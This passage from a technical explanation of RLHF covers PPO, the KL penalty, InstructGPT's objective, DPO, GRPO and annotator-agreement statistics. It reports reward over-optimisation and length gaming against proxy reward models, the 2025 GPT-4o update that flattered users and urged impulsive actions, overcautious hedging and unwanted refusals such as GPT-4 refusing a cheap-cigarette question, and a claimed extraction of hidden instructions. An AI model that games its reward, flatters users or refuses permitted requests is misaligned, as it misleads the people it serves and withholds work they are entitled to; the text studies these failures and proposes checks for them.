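2. The policy writes a response, picking each token at random according to its own probabilities.
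3. The reward model scores the finished response at 1.8.
4. The software deducts the KL penalty, which comes to 0.3 over the whole response and leaves 1.5.
5. The value function had predicted a net reward of 1.1 from the prompt alone. The response did 0.4 better than expected, and this difference is the advantage.
6. PPO adjusts the policy's parameters to make tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.

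For InstructGPT, each of the 31,144 prompts came up about eight times in the course of training.

Using the advantage instead of the raw score avoids the problem that scores for different prompts are not comparable. If the reward model gives every response to one prompt 5 points too many, the value function learns to predict the extra 5 points and the advantage stays the same. A response with a net reward of 1.5 has a negative advantage if the value function predicted 2.

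The reward model gives one score for a response of up to about 1,000 tokens, so PPO also needs a way to assign credit to individual tokens. The value function helps by making a new prediction after every token. If its prediction rises from 1.1 to 1.3 when the response states the right answer, that token gets a credit of 0.2, minus the KL penalty for that token. OpenAI used generalised advantage estimation, which adds later changes in the prediction to this credit, usually giving less weight to changes that are further away.

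A value function that predicted badly would assign credit to the wrong tokens. Starting it from the reward model gave it some ability to evaluate text before PPO began. During training, PPO adjusted it to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and the rewards that responses earned.

### Limiting each update

For InstructGPT, PPO split each batch of 512 responses into eight groups of 64 and updated the policy once on each group. After the first update, the policy differed slightly from the one that had generated the remaining responses. Schulman and colleagues warned that repeated updates on the same data often change a policy so much that they ruin it.

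PPO deals with this by tracking a ratio for each token. The ratio, written ρ here, is the probability that the current policy gives the token divided by the probability it had when the policy wrote the response. PPO then maximises the following, where A is the advantage:

L = E[min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)]

The clip function replaces any ratio below 1 − ε with 1 − ε and any ratio above 1 + ε with 1 + ε. OpenAI set ε to 0.2 for InstructGPT, so the range was 0.8 to 1.2. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 when the policy wrote it:

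| Advantage | New probability | Ratio | Unclipped value | Clipped value | Smaller value | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.4 | 0.11 | 1.1 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 | PPO keeps raising it |
| +0.4 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.48 | No further push |
| −0.4 | 0.05 | 0.5 | −0.20 | −0.32 | −0.32 | No further push |
| −0.4 | 0.15 | 1.5 | −0.60 | −0.48 | −0.60 | PPO lowers it |

In the second and third rows, the token's probability has already moved far enough in the right direction, and moving it further would not change the result. In the last row, a bad token has become more likely, perhaps as a side effect of changes to other tokens. Because PPO takes the smaller value, the update still pushes that token's probability back down at full strength. The clip removes any gain from moving a probability beyond the range, but the probability can still end up there.

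Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs of each. On their scale, 0 was the score of a random policy and 1 the best result. Clipping at 0.2 gave an average of 0.82. With no limit on how far the policy could change, the average was −0.39, worse than acting at random, because training went very badly on one task. Replacing the clip with a penalty on change gave an average of 0.74 at best. The policies were networks with only two hidden layers of 64 units, so while the results are good evidence that a limit is needed, they are weak evidence about the right limit for a language model.

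The clip limits how much the policy can change on each batch, but it doesn't limit the total change over training. Because the limit is reset relative to the current policy with every batch, a token whose probability rises by 20% per batch is about six times as likely after ten batches, and InstructGPT's training ran for 500. The KL penalty measures how far the policy has moved from where it began.

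### InstructGPT's full objective

Ouyang and colleagues give the whole objective, which training tries to make as large as possible:

objective(φ) = E[r_θ(x, y) − β log(π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x))] + γ E_pretrain[log π_RL(x)]

The new symbols mean:

- φ: the parameters of the policy
- π_RL(y|x) and π_SFT(y|x): the probabilities that the policy and the SFT model give to response y after prompt x
- β: the strength of the KL penalty, which OpenAI set to 0.02
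- γ: the strength of the pre-training term, which OpenAI set to 27.8
- E_pretrain: an average over text from GPT-3's pre-training data

The pre-training term rewards the policy for still predicting ordinary text well. OpenAI added it because PPO alone had lowered performance on some public benchmarks, and called the resulting models PPO-ptx. "InstructGPT" refers to these models unless the paper states otherwise. When γ is 0, the objective is the same as in plain PPO.

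OpenAI chose the pre-training coefficient of 27.8 by trial. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, any value from 20 upwards recovered the lost performance on the two benchmarks used for tuning, and 27.8 worked for all three model sizes. This doesn't mean that pre-training was about 28 times as important as the reward, because the two terms are on different scales. OpenAI used eight pre-training examples for every response, which doubled the training time. With four, the policy often got worse at predicting pre-training text as training went on. Using 32 looked better in early tests but took several times as long.

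Strengthening the KL penalty did not work as a substitute, though it would have been simpler. When OpenAI raised the penalty's coefficient, β, to 2, a hundred times its usual value, the benchmark results still did not fully recover and the reward fell sharply.

### How the KL penalty works

The penalty depends on the log-ratio, which is the logarithm inside the first term. The log-ratio is zero if the policy and the SFT model are equally likely to write a response, and positive if the policy is more likely to write it.

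Suppose one response scores 2.4 and has a log-ratio of 60. The penalty is 0.02 × 60 = 1.2, so the response nets 1.2. A second response to the same prompt scores 1.8, but its log-ratio is 15, so it loses 0.3 and nets 1.5. Training favours the second response despite its lower score. If both are 100 tokens long, the policy gives each token of the first response about 1.8 times the probability that the SFT model does, on average, compared with about 1.2 times for the second.

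The log-ratio can be negative for a single response, which turns the penalty into a small bonus. Its average over the policy's responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is never negative and gives the penalty its name.

If training could run to perfection without the pre-training term, the best possible policy would be:

π*(y|x) = π_SFT(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

This takes the SFT model's probability for each response, multiplies it by the exponential of the score divided by β, and then divides by Z(x), the total over all possible responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Substituting π* into the objective turns it into:

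β log Z(x) − β KL(π, π*)

Z(x) does not depend on the policy, so training can only reduce the divergence from π*, which reaches its minimum of zero when the policy equals π*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a belief update, in which the SFT model is the starting belief about what to write and the reward is the evidence.

Under the best policy, the reward minus the KL penalty is the same for every response to a prompt, β log Z(x). In the example, it is 1.2 for the response with reward 2.4 and 1.5 for the response with reward 1.8, so training still has to move some probability from the first to the second.

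The formula also shows how weak a penalty of 0.02 is in the long run. A lead of 0.1 in score multiplies the odds between two responses by exp(5), or about 148. A lead of 0.4 outweighs odds of almost 500 million to one in the SFT model. The best policy at this setting would therefore write almost nothing but the responses the reward model scores highest, including some that the SFT model would almost never produce. InstructGPT's training ended after 256,000 responses, probably well short of this point. The penalty still made a difference, as annotators gave the best ratings to models trained with β between about 0.01 and 0.02 and poor ratings to those trained with β at 0 or 2.

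### Over-optimisation

Using human annotators to find out when to stop training against a reward model would require a great many judgements at every stage of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this by replacing the annotators with a model.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as a "gold" reward model, whose scores were treated as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers used 90% of these comparisons to train smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then trained policies against the proxies. They could check a policy's gold score at any point, but did not train the policy on it. They also tried best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one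 with the highest proxy score, leaving the policy unchanged.

The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Gao and colleagues fitted curves to the gold score, using d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b d)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b log d)

Here a sets how fast quality improves at first and b sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it, with separate values for each method. To illustrate the shape for reinforcement learning with invented values, if a is 1 and b is 0.4, the gold score peaks at about 1.8 when d is 4.5 and returns to zero when d is 12.2. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve is less satisfactory near the start, where it implies an infinitely steep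 improvement.

Larger proxies had a smaller b, but in reinforcement learning the same a fitted every proxy size, so a better reward model mainly postponed the decline. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Repeating the same 2,000 four times brought no improvement. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

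Noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall in true quality on its own. If true quality and random noise vary by the same amount, true quality still rises by half of any gain in the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to responses unlike any the proxy had learned from. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the proxy learns to reward length and keeps doing so after extra length stops helping.

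This also explains why it helps to collect new comparisons during training, as Anthropic did with its weekly updates. Assuming a and b stay constant, Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds b × d × log k to the final gold score. They expected the formula to fail if the rounds became too short.

Gao and colleagues' result on the KL penalty is harder to reconcile with InstructGPT. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, and a penalty made it stop moving sooner, as ending the run early would have. A penalty also widened the gap between the proxy score and the gold score, so they set it to zero in their other experiments. But OpenAI's annotators had disliked models trained without one. Both results make sense if, in a run of fixed length, a policy without a penalty moves past the point where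 the gold score peaks. Gao and colleagues also cautioned that their finding might depend heavily on the training settings.

One example from the paper shows both over-optimisation and a limit of the experiment. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best of 10 gave "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. Best of 100 gave a sentence about tornadoes, which the proxy scored far higher but the gold model scored at −0.34. Best of 30,000 gave a description of a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, above the sponge. The researchers noted that single questions are noisier than the averages, but the last result also shows that the gold model has its own faults. Because the experiment measures only the gap between a proxy and a larger reward model, and not the further gap between the larger model and what people want, real over-optimisation could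 be worse than the curves show.

The proxy score keeps rising after the quality of responses peaks, so a developer can't use it to find the peak. The general check is to have people compare responses from several points in training. But people only notice the faults they are looking for, and three faults have been common enough to need separate checks.

### Hedging

InstructGPT hedged heavily when asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. Its answer began with the claim that nobody could predict the result accurately, listed the cannonball's size, weight and density among the unknowns, and only then mentioned that the pumpkin might be obliterated. Ouyang and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the fault and did not measure how often it occurred. The instruction to reward humility plausibly contributed to the hedging, but they did not test this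 by training a model on data collected without it.

A check for hedging has to count informative answers separately from truthful ones, because a noncommittal answer is rarely false. TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, measures both. With an ordinary question-and-answer prompt, the largest InstructGPT model gave truthful answers 71% of the time and answers that were both truthful and informative 69% of the time. When the prompt told it to reply "I have no comment" if it was unsure, truthful answers fell to 61% and answers that were both truthful and informative fell to about 32%, so nearly half of the truthful answers were uninformative.

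So on these questions the model rarely gave empty answers unless the prompt allowed it to decline. TruthfulQA is a poor test of the pumpkin problem, though, because its questions are meant to be tricky. A more direct check would use easy questions with one clear answer and count how often the model fails to give it, before and after PPO.

### Length

Stiennon and colleagues had already found that their reward model undervalued shorter summaries. Gao and colleagues mention seeing optimised policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much of PPO's apparent improvement came from length.

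Researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models on three datasets: human choices between long answers to questions, upvotes on technical answers, and artificial preferences between replies in a conversation. The average length of the models' outputs rose on all three, and on the human-labelled questions it went from 100 tokens to 230.

The researchers sorted responses into bands of 20 tokens and compared the scores before and after PPO within each band. If PPO had improved the content, scores should have risen among responses of similar length. On the human-labelled dataset, only 2% of the gain in reward remained within the bands. About 27% remained for the conversations and 53% for the technical answers, which had little room to grow because they were already close to the length limit.

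Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a rule that rewarded responses for approaching a target length. On the human-labelled dataset, the resulting model beat the SFT model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for ordinary PPO. On the conversations it won 64%, against 63%. These reward models therefore contributed little that a crude rule could not. Language models judged the comparisons and may favour length themselves, but that can't fully explain these wins, because picking the longest of eight SFT responses won only 48% on the human-labelled dataset, even though those responses were longer than the ones from the length rule. Training on length under a KL penalty evidently improved something else.

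Tripling the KL penalty cut the average answer length on the human-labelled dataset from 230 tokens to 120, but the model then won only 45% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. None of the remedies worked on every dataset. Longer answers can be better, so an increase in length justifies running the check but doesn't prove a fault.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, agreed with their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

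OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added, among other changes, a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer agreeable responses, and OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

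OpenAI called this an early assessment, and it published no experiment that removed only the new reward and kept everything else the same. Part of the cause may have been the model's hidden instructions rather than its training. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker claimed to have extracted these instructions before and after the withdrawal and found differences that could explain some of the flattery. OpenAI first changed the instructions as a quick remedy, but still had to withdraw the model.

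The case differs from InstructGPT because the feedback came from users judging replies to themselves. InstructGPT's annotators worked from written instructions and had little reason to enjoy compliments meant for someone else. OpenAI's own guidelines for the model discouraged sycophancy, as former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out to Fortune, but the rewards in this update produced it.

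OpenAI's checks before release failed to stop the sycophantic update. The results of its standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' reactions. Those reactions could not have exposed the sycophancy, because the same kind of evidence had helped to cause it.

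OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy but did not describe them. A simple test is to ask the same question several times and change only the opinion the user expresses. If the facts in the answer change with the opinion, the model is being sycophantic. The test also works for feedback on writing, if the user claims to have written the piece in one version of the prompt and to dislike it in another.

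### What has replaced or joined PPO

PPO needs a reward model, a value function and a constant supply of new responses, and each of these can go wrong. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed how to do without all three. The method, DPO, starts from the formula for the best policy under the KL penalty and turns it round. If π* follows from the reward, the reward must also follow from π*:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

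In practice nobody can calculate Z(x), since it runs over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels out. That leaves a loss that depends only on the policy and the SFT model:

loss = −log σ(β log(π(y_w|x) / π_SFT(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_SFT(y_l|x)))

Suppose β is 0.1, the preferred response has a log-ratio of 2 and the rejected one has a log-ratio of −1. Multiplying the difference by β gives 0.3, so the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is 0.57 and the loss is 0.55. Training raises the preferred response's log-ratio relative to the rejected one's, much as reward model training does with their scores. DPO needs two networks instead of PPO's four.

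The original direct preference optimization (DPO) paper reported results similar to or better than PPO's with almost no tuning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists simplicity and more stable training as DPO's main attractions. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) adds that a good reward model is hard to train and that a bad one can badly damage the policy.

DPO does not get rid of over-optimisation, however. The original paper reported a slight drop in performance in one experiment and raised over-optimisation as a possible cause. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, later work found the same rise and fall in methods without a reward model. This is to be expected because the policy contains an implicit reward learned from the same limited comparisons. Standard DPO also trains on a fixed set of responses, so nobody judges the new kinds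 of response the policy starts to write.

Group-relative methods keep reinforcement learning but drop the value function. The best known is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The policy generates several responses to the same prompt, and GRPO uses their average score as the expected score. If four responses score 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5, the average is 1.25, and the best response is 0.75 above it. GRPO divides this difference by the spread of the scores to get the advantage, which it applies to every token in the response. GRPO doesn't need a large network for the value function, but it needs more responses per prompt and credits individual tokens less precisely. It suits mathematics and programming, where software can check many answers with little computation and no reward model is necessary.

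Researchers are also still revising the clip, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes an update without it. PPO remains in use as a reference point, and Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which runs from the basics to reasoning models, still teaches it among the core methods. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update describes a familiar procedure, though it does not name an algorithm. The model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI rates them, and training makes the higher-rated ones more likely. The ratings now combine several signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and OpenAI has to decide how much each one counts.

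## Measuring how often annotators agree

A reward model learns a single scale of quality, so it matters how much annotators agree about quality. Researchers measure this by having several people judge the same responses. Ziegler and colleagues gave 5% of their questions to five annotators, and Stiennon and colleagues drew 10–20% of each annotator's questions from a shared pool. The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two annotators give the same judgement. The annotators who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, give or take 1.5 percentage points.

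### Correcting for chance

Two people who choose between two responses by tossing coins will still agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement rate and p_e is the rate expected if the annotators' choices were statistically independent. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If annotators pick each of two options equally often, p_e is 0.5, and InstructGPT's agreement rate of 0.726 gives a kappa of (0.726 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.45.

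Suppose every item divides annotators in the same proportion, with a share p preferring the more popular response. Two annotators agree if both pick the popular response or both pick the other one, so p² + (1 − p)² = 0.726, which gives a p of about 0.84. About 16% of choices would then go against the majority, even though two annotators disagree 27% of the time.

The same agreement rate could also arise if annotators were unanimous on 45% of items and evenly split on the other 55%, where there would be no majority view to learn. A reward model that always picked the more popular response, which is the best it can do, would match 84% of individual choices in the first case but only about 73% in the second. InstructGPT's reward models matched 72.4% of the choices of the people they had learned from, which would be well short of the limit in the first case but close to it in the second.

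In Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation data, most disagreements between annotators were probably on items where a majority view existed. Agreement with the researchers rose from 72% for a single annotator to 77% for the most common choice of three. Voting can't raise agreement on evenly split items. If every item had divided people in the same proportion, and the researchers had judged as the annotators did, voting would have raised agreement to about 78%, close to the observed rate.

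### The early figures

The table gives agreement rates from four projects between 2019 and 2022. The figures in brackets are kappas, calculated by assuming that annotators picked each option equally often.

| Project | Task | Chance | Two researchers | Researcher and annotator | Two annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Most cheerful of four continuations | 25% | 62 ± 5% (0.49) | 44 ± 5% (0.25) | 38 ± 2% (0.17) |
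| Ziegler and colleagues | Best of four summaries | 25% | 61 ± 5% (0.48) | 38 ± 5% (0.17) | 46 ± 2% (0.28) |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Better of two summaries | 50% | 73 ± 4% (0.46) | 77 ± 2% (0.54) | 72% (0.44) |
| Ouyang and colleagues, training annotators | Responses to varied requests | 50% | – | – | 72.6 ± 1.5% (0.45) |
| Ouyang and colleagues, held-out annotators | Responses to varied requests | 50% | – | – | 77.3 ± 1.3% (0.55) |
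| Bai and colleagues | One of two replies in a conversation | 50% | – | about 63% (0.26) | – |

The main text of the 2019 paper gives 38% and 46% as the rates of agreement between researchers and annotators, but its appendix gives them as the rates between two annotators. The appendix is probably right, since it lists all three kinds of pair with margins of error. Either way, the researchers agreed with one another much more than the annotators agreed with the researchers or with other annotators.

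These rates are hard to rank because they don't all measure agreement between the same kinds of people. Ouyang and colleagues called their rates "quite high" and pointed to the 73% among Stiennon's researchers. Bai and colleagues called their 63% poor compared with both OpenAI projects. But the 63% is a rate between researchers and crowdworkers, so the closest equivalent is the 77% in the summarisation project, and InstructGPT has no equivalent. The 63% also comes from about 320 examples, which leaves a margin of roughly 5 points either way.

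Kappa only partly corrects for the number of options. Suppose two of four responses are equally good and the other two are equally bad. Two sensible annotators asked to pick the best of the four will agree half the time, for a kappa of 0.33. If they compare the same responses in pairs, they will agree on all four pairs that match a good response with a bad one, and half the time on the other two. Their agreement rate is then 83% and their kappa is 0.67, even though their opinions haven't changed.

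Some pairs are also much harder to judge than others. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, researchers agreed about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same RLHF-trained policy, and about 80% when one came from a supervised model and the other from a person. That gap is about as large as the one between the highest and lowest two-option rates in the table. When the researchers discussed the comparisons, they agreed about 95% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues also left out any comparison where either person was indifferent, which removes some of the closest calls and should raise the rate.

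Agreement also depends on the question annotators are asked. *Safe RLHF* (2023), which proposes training on helpfulness and safety separately, reports that crowdworkers agreed on 69.0% of judgements about helpfulness and 66.5% of judgements about safety. When they gave one overall preference between responses from the same collection, agreement fell to 61.7%. An overall preference requires annotators to decide how much helpfulness and safety each count, and they can disagree about that even if they agree on which response is more helpful and which is safer.

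Data with a low agreement rate can still be useful. When Stiennon and colleagues left out the annotators who agreed least with others, the reward model did not become more accurate.

### Why did the unscreened annotators agree more?

OpenAI hired a second group of annotators through the same companies to test whether InstructGPT suited people who had not helped train it. These held-out annotators produced no training data and did not take the screening test. They agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened team.

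This is odd because OpenAI had chosen the first team partly for agreement with its researchers, and people who agree with the same researchers should tend to agree with one another. The 4.7-point gap is more than twice its margin of error, so it is unlikely to be due to sampling error. Ouyang and colleagues reported both rates in the same sentence but did not comment on the difference.

The simplest explanation is that the held-out annotators judged easier pairs. They took part only in evaluation, which often compared a strong model with a weak one, while the training rankings mostly compared responses from similar SFT models. In the evaluations, annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time. If two annotators each preferred InstructGPT on 85% of prompts, independently of each other, they would still agree on 74.5% of comparisons (0.85² + 0.15²). However, this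 explains the gap only if the training annotators' 72.6% agreement rate came mostly from the training rankings.

Unscreened annotators might also have relied on the same shortcuts, such as preferring the longer response, which would make them agree often whether or not the shortcut picked the better response. This may have happened in the 2019 summarisation data, where annotators agreed with one another more often (46%) than with the researchers (38%). Some of them may have been checking only for copied sentences.

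The screening itself could also have lowered agreement. OpenAI looked for people who were alert to sensitive text, and someone who notices more problems in a response has more to weigh against its merits. The published figures are compatible with any of these explanations, but the first seems most likely because the difficulty of the pairs affected agreement so much in the summarisation project.

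### Testing the models on new people

The agreement rates describe only the annotators. OpenAI also ran two tests of whether what its models had learned would carry over to other people.

In its InstructGPT study, OpenAI divided its training annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested the models on the fifth. It repeated this until each group had been left out once, using three random seeds. The reward models predicted 69.6 ± 0.9% of the choices of annotators in the group left out, compared with 72.4 ± 0.4% for those in the groups they were trained on. Random guessing would get 50%, so the models lost about an eighth of their advantage over chance with new annotators. They had evidently learned mostly the preferences the annotators shared and only a little about individual tastes. But OpenAI had screened and instructed all five groups in the same way, so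 this test can't show how well a reward model would predict the choices of outsiders.

In the second test, the unscreened annotators preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training annotators did. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that the models were not simply overfitting to the people who had trained them. That conclusion is reasonable, but GPT-3 was a weak baseline that often failed to attempt the task, as in the moon landing example. People with very different ideas about tone, caution or politics can all prefer an answer to a list of further questions. Two groups can also prefer InstructGPT at the same overall rate while disagreeing about individual prompts.

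Ouyang and colleagues called this second test preliminary and said more work was needed on broader groups of users and on inputs where people disagree about what the model should do. We can learn little about those inputs from either test, because both average over all kinds of prompt. Annotators marked only 6.9% of the reward model's training prompts as containing sensitive content, and 1.1% as asking for a moral judgement. If a reward model had done no better than chance on the sensitive prompts, its overall accuracy would have dropped by only about 1.5 points.

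OpenAI had only one label for most comparisons, so it could not readily find the contested prompts in its own data. Ouyang and colleagues suggested having several people label the same examples to identify those prompts.

### Datasets with several judgements for each pair

Two datasets from 2024 made it possible to measure agreement on a larger scale. MultiPref has 10,461 pairs of responses to 5,323 prompts, and four people judged each pair. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), which trains reward models on this data, two of the four were experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two were crowdworkers, from a pool of 227 people. They called a tie in about 26% of their judgements. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, with three to five annotators for each. They rated each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness instead of comparing the two directly.

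The datasets' creators originally published only combined labels. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained and released the individual judgements. They counted a pair of responses as diverging if its annotators disagreed about which was better, unless every judgement was a tie or a slight preference. For HelpSteer2, they treated a one-point difference in ratings as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

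| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators per pair | 4 | 3–5 |
| Diverging pairs | 39% | 24% |
| Pairs where each response had someone significantly preferring it | 11% | 15% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.268 | 0.389 |

The disagreements in the third row are harder to attribute to indecision, because those annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions. HelpSteer2 has fewer diverging pairs than MultiPref but more of these strong conflicts, so which dataset has more disagreement depends on the measure, even when the same researchers analyse both.

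The 39% isn't directly comparable with InstructGPT's figure, where two people disagreed on 27% of comparisons, because four people have more chances to disagree than two. If four of InstructGPT's annotators had judged every pair without ties, their agreement rate implies that at least one would have dissented on about half of the pairs, whether disagreement was spread evenly or concentrated on items where opinion was evenly split. The kappas aren't comparable with InstructGPT's 0.45 either. The weighted version accounts for ties and the strength of each preference, and gives large disagreements more weight than small ones.

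Developers can also remove disagreement from a dataset before releasing it. NVIDIA's original release of HelpSteer2 left out samples with high disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues had to put them back. *ResponseRank* kept only one randomly chosen judgement per MultiPref pair for training, to simulate typical RLHF data collection. Collecting one judgement per comparison, as InstructGPT did, was evidently still normal in late 2025.

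*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of whether AI assistants support their users' ability to make their own decisions, had 468 crowdworkers rate 900 responses, with about five people rating each one. Each person's scores agreed with the average of the others' at 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. OpenAI's o3 model agreed better with the average human score, at 0.58. When the researchers looked at cases where o3 and the crowdworkers differed, they tended to side with o3. They suggested that the workers might have lacked knowledge of the subject or spent too little time on the task.

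## Why annotators disagree about what is appropriate

The GPT-4 technical report includes the example prompt "Where do I find cheap cigarettes?" An early version of GPT-4 refused to answer, counting cheap cigarettes among "illegal or harmful products", and warned about the dangers of smoking. A later version suggested discount tobacco shops, duty-free shops, websites and Native American reservations, and gave a health warning before and after the list.

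OpenAI presents the second reply as better because it had classed the prompt as allowed. An annotator who didn't know that would have had little basis for choosing between the replies. Adults can legally buy cigarettes, so the second reply answers a lawful question. But the person asking might be fifteen, and cheaper cigarettes probably mean more smoking. Another annotator might want the answer without two warnings that smoking is harmful. InstructGPT's instructions asked for helpful responses and warned against bad real-world advice, so an annotator could have defended either reply.

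According to OpenAI, unwanted refusals like this one "can arise when instructions to labelers were underspecified". This is plausible because annotators without a rule have to make up their own, and their rules will differ. But OpenAI did not report an experiment that changed only the instructions. A rule about tobacco would settle the cigarette case, but it would not resolve many of the annotators' other disagreements.

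### Ambiguity, taste, refusals and errors

Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement by reading pairs of responses that annotators had disagreed about in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They drew up a list of ten causes from 100 pairs in each dataset. Three of the researchers then applied the list to 50 more pairs from each. A disagreement can have several causes, so each column adds up to about 160%.

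| Type | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model can do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | An answer against a refusal | 5% | 4% |
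| Refusals | One refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False statements or broken output | 14% | 24% |

One ambiguous request was "Pretend you are a postgresql server." PostgreSQL is a database program. One response was written as an introduction from a robust and scalable server, while the other displayed a command prompt. The user may have wanted role play or a simulator to practise on, and the annotators couldn't ask which.

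Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. One model wrote 356 words on whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and another wrote 53. Annotators as a group tend to favour longer responses, but Zhang and colleagues found that individuals often disagree about how much detail they want. Annotators also disagree about how technical a response should be. A user who had overheard the term "Schrodinger's cat" got one explanation that included the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics and another that was more general. Which is better depends on how much physics the reader knows.

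In MultiPref, annotators disagreed over two refusals four times as often as over an answer and a refusal. For example, one user asked why Latinos are privileged. One model replied that Latinos, like all people, can experience both privilege and oppression, while the other apologised and said that the assumption was wrong. Annotators disagreed about which response was better, although neither accepted the premise. So a developer who tells annotators when the model should refuse also has to tell them how it should refuse. OpenAI's rules for GPT-4 covered both. The HelpSteer2 sample had no disagreements of this kind, which suggests that the frequencies depend heavily on what users asked.

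In the last category, a response contains a mistake that some annotators miss or consider less serious than others do. One user asked for an algorithm to solve a problem in number theory, and a model recommended the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers but does not solve the problem. An annotator who doesn't know the mathematics could easily prefer that response. An expert could settle this disagreement, unlike the one about how long an answer about necklaces should be.

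Zhang and colleagues concluded that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotator mistakes, because over 75% involved factors such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt. The evidence is indirect because the researchers inferred the causes from the text. Two responses almost always differ in length, so length can look like the cause even if an annotator clicked carelessly. The researchers also agreed only moderately with one another about the causes, with a kappa of 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. The samples were so small that a figure of 20% could easily be off by 10 points.

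### Different readings of the same word

Annotators can also disagree because they understand the question differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Suppose a user writes that they have failed an exam, and one response explains how to resit it while the other consoles them. Two annotators might agree that the first is more practical and the second is kinder, and still disagree about which is more helpful.

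The evidence is better for the word "harmful", which Anthropic left undefined for its red-teaming workers. Chehbouni and colleagues sorted the workers' prompts into ten clusters, including racist language, theft, violence, drugs, privacy and harmful pranks. They labelled one cluster "irrelevant" because its prompts, such as one asking whether time flows only forward, were unlikely to produce anything harmful. The prompts show how differently the workers understood their task, but not how they compared the responses.

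Disagreements about what a word means can look like disagreements about values, but they have a different remedy. A developer can define a word that annotators read differently, but if annotators want different things from a model, the developer has to decide whom to satisfy or build a model that adapts to each of them. Asking the same people again won't distinguish the two kinds of disagreement, because an annotator who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will probably do so next week as well. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators about how they interpret the criteria, or testing statistically whether an item works differently in different groups.

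### Values and background

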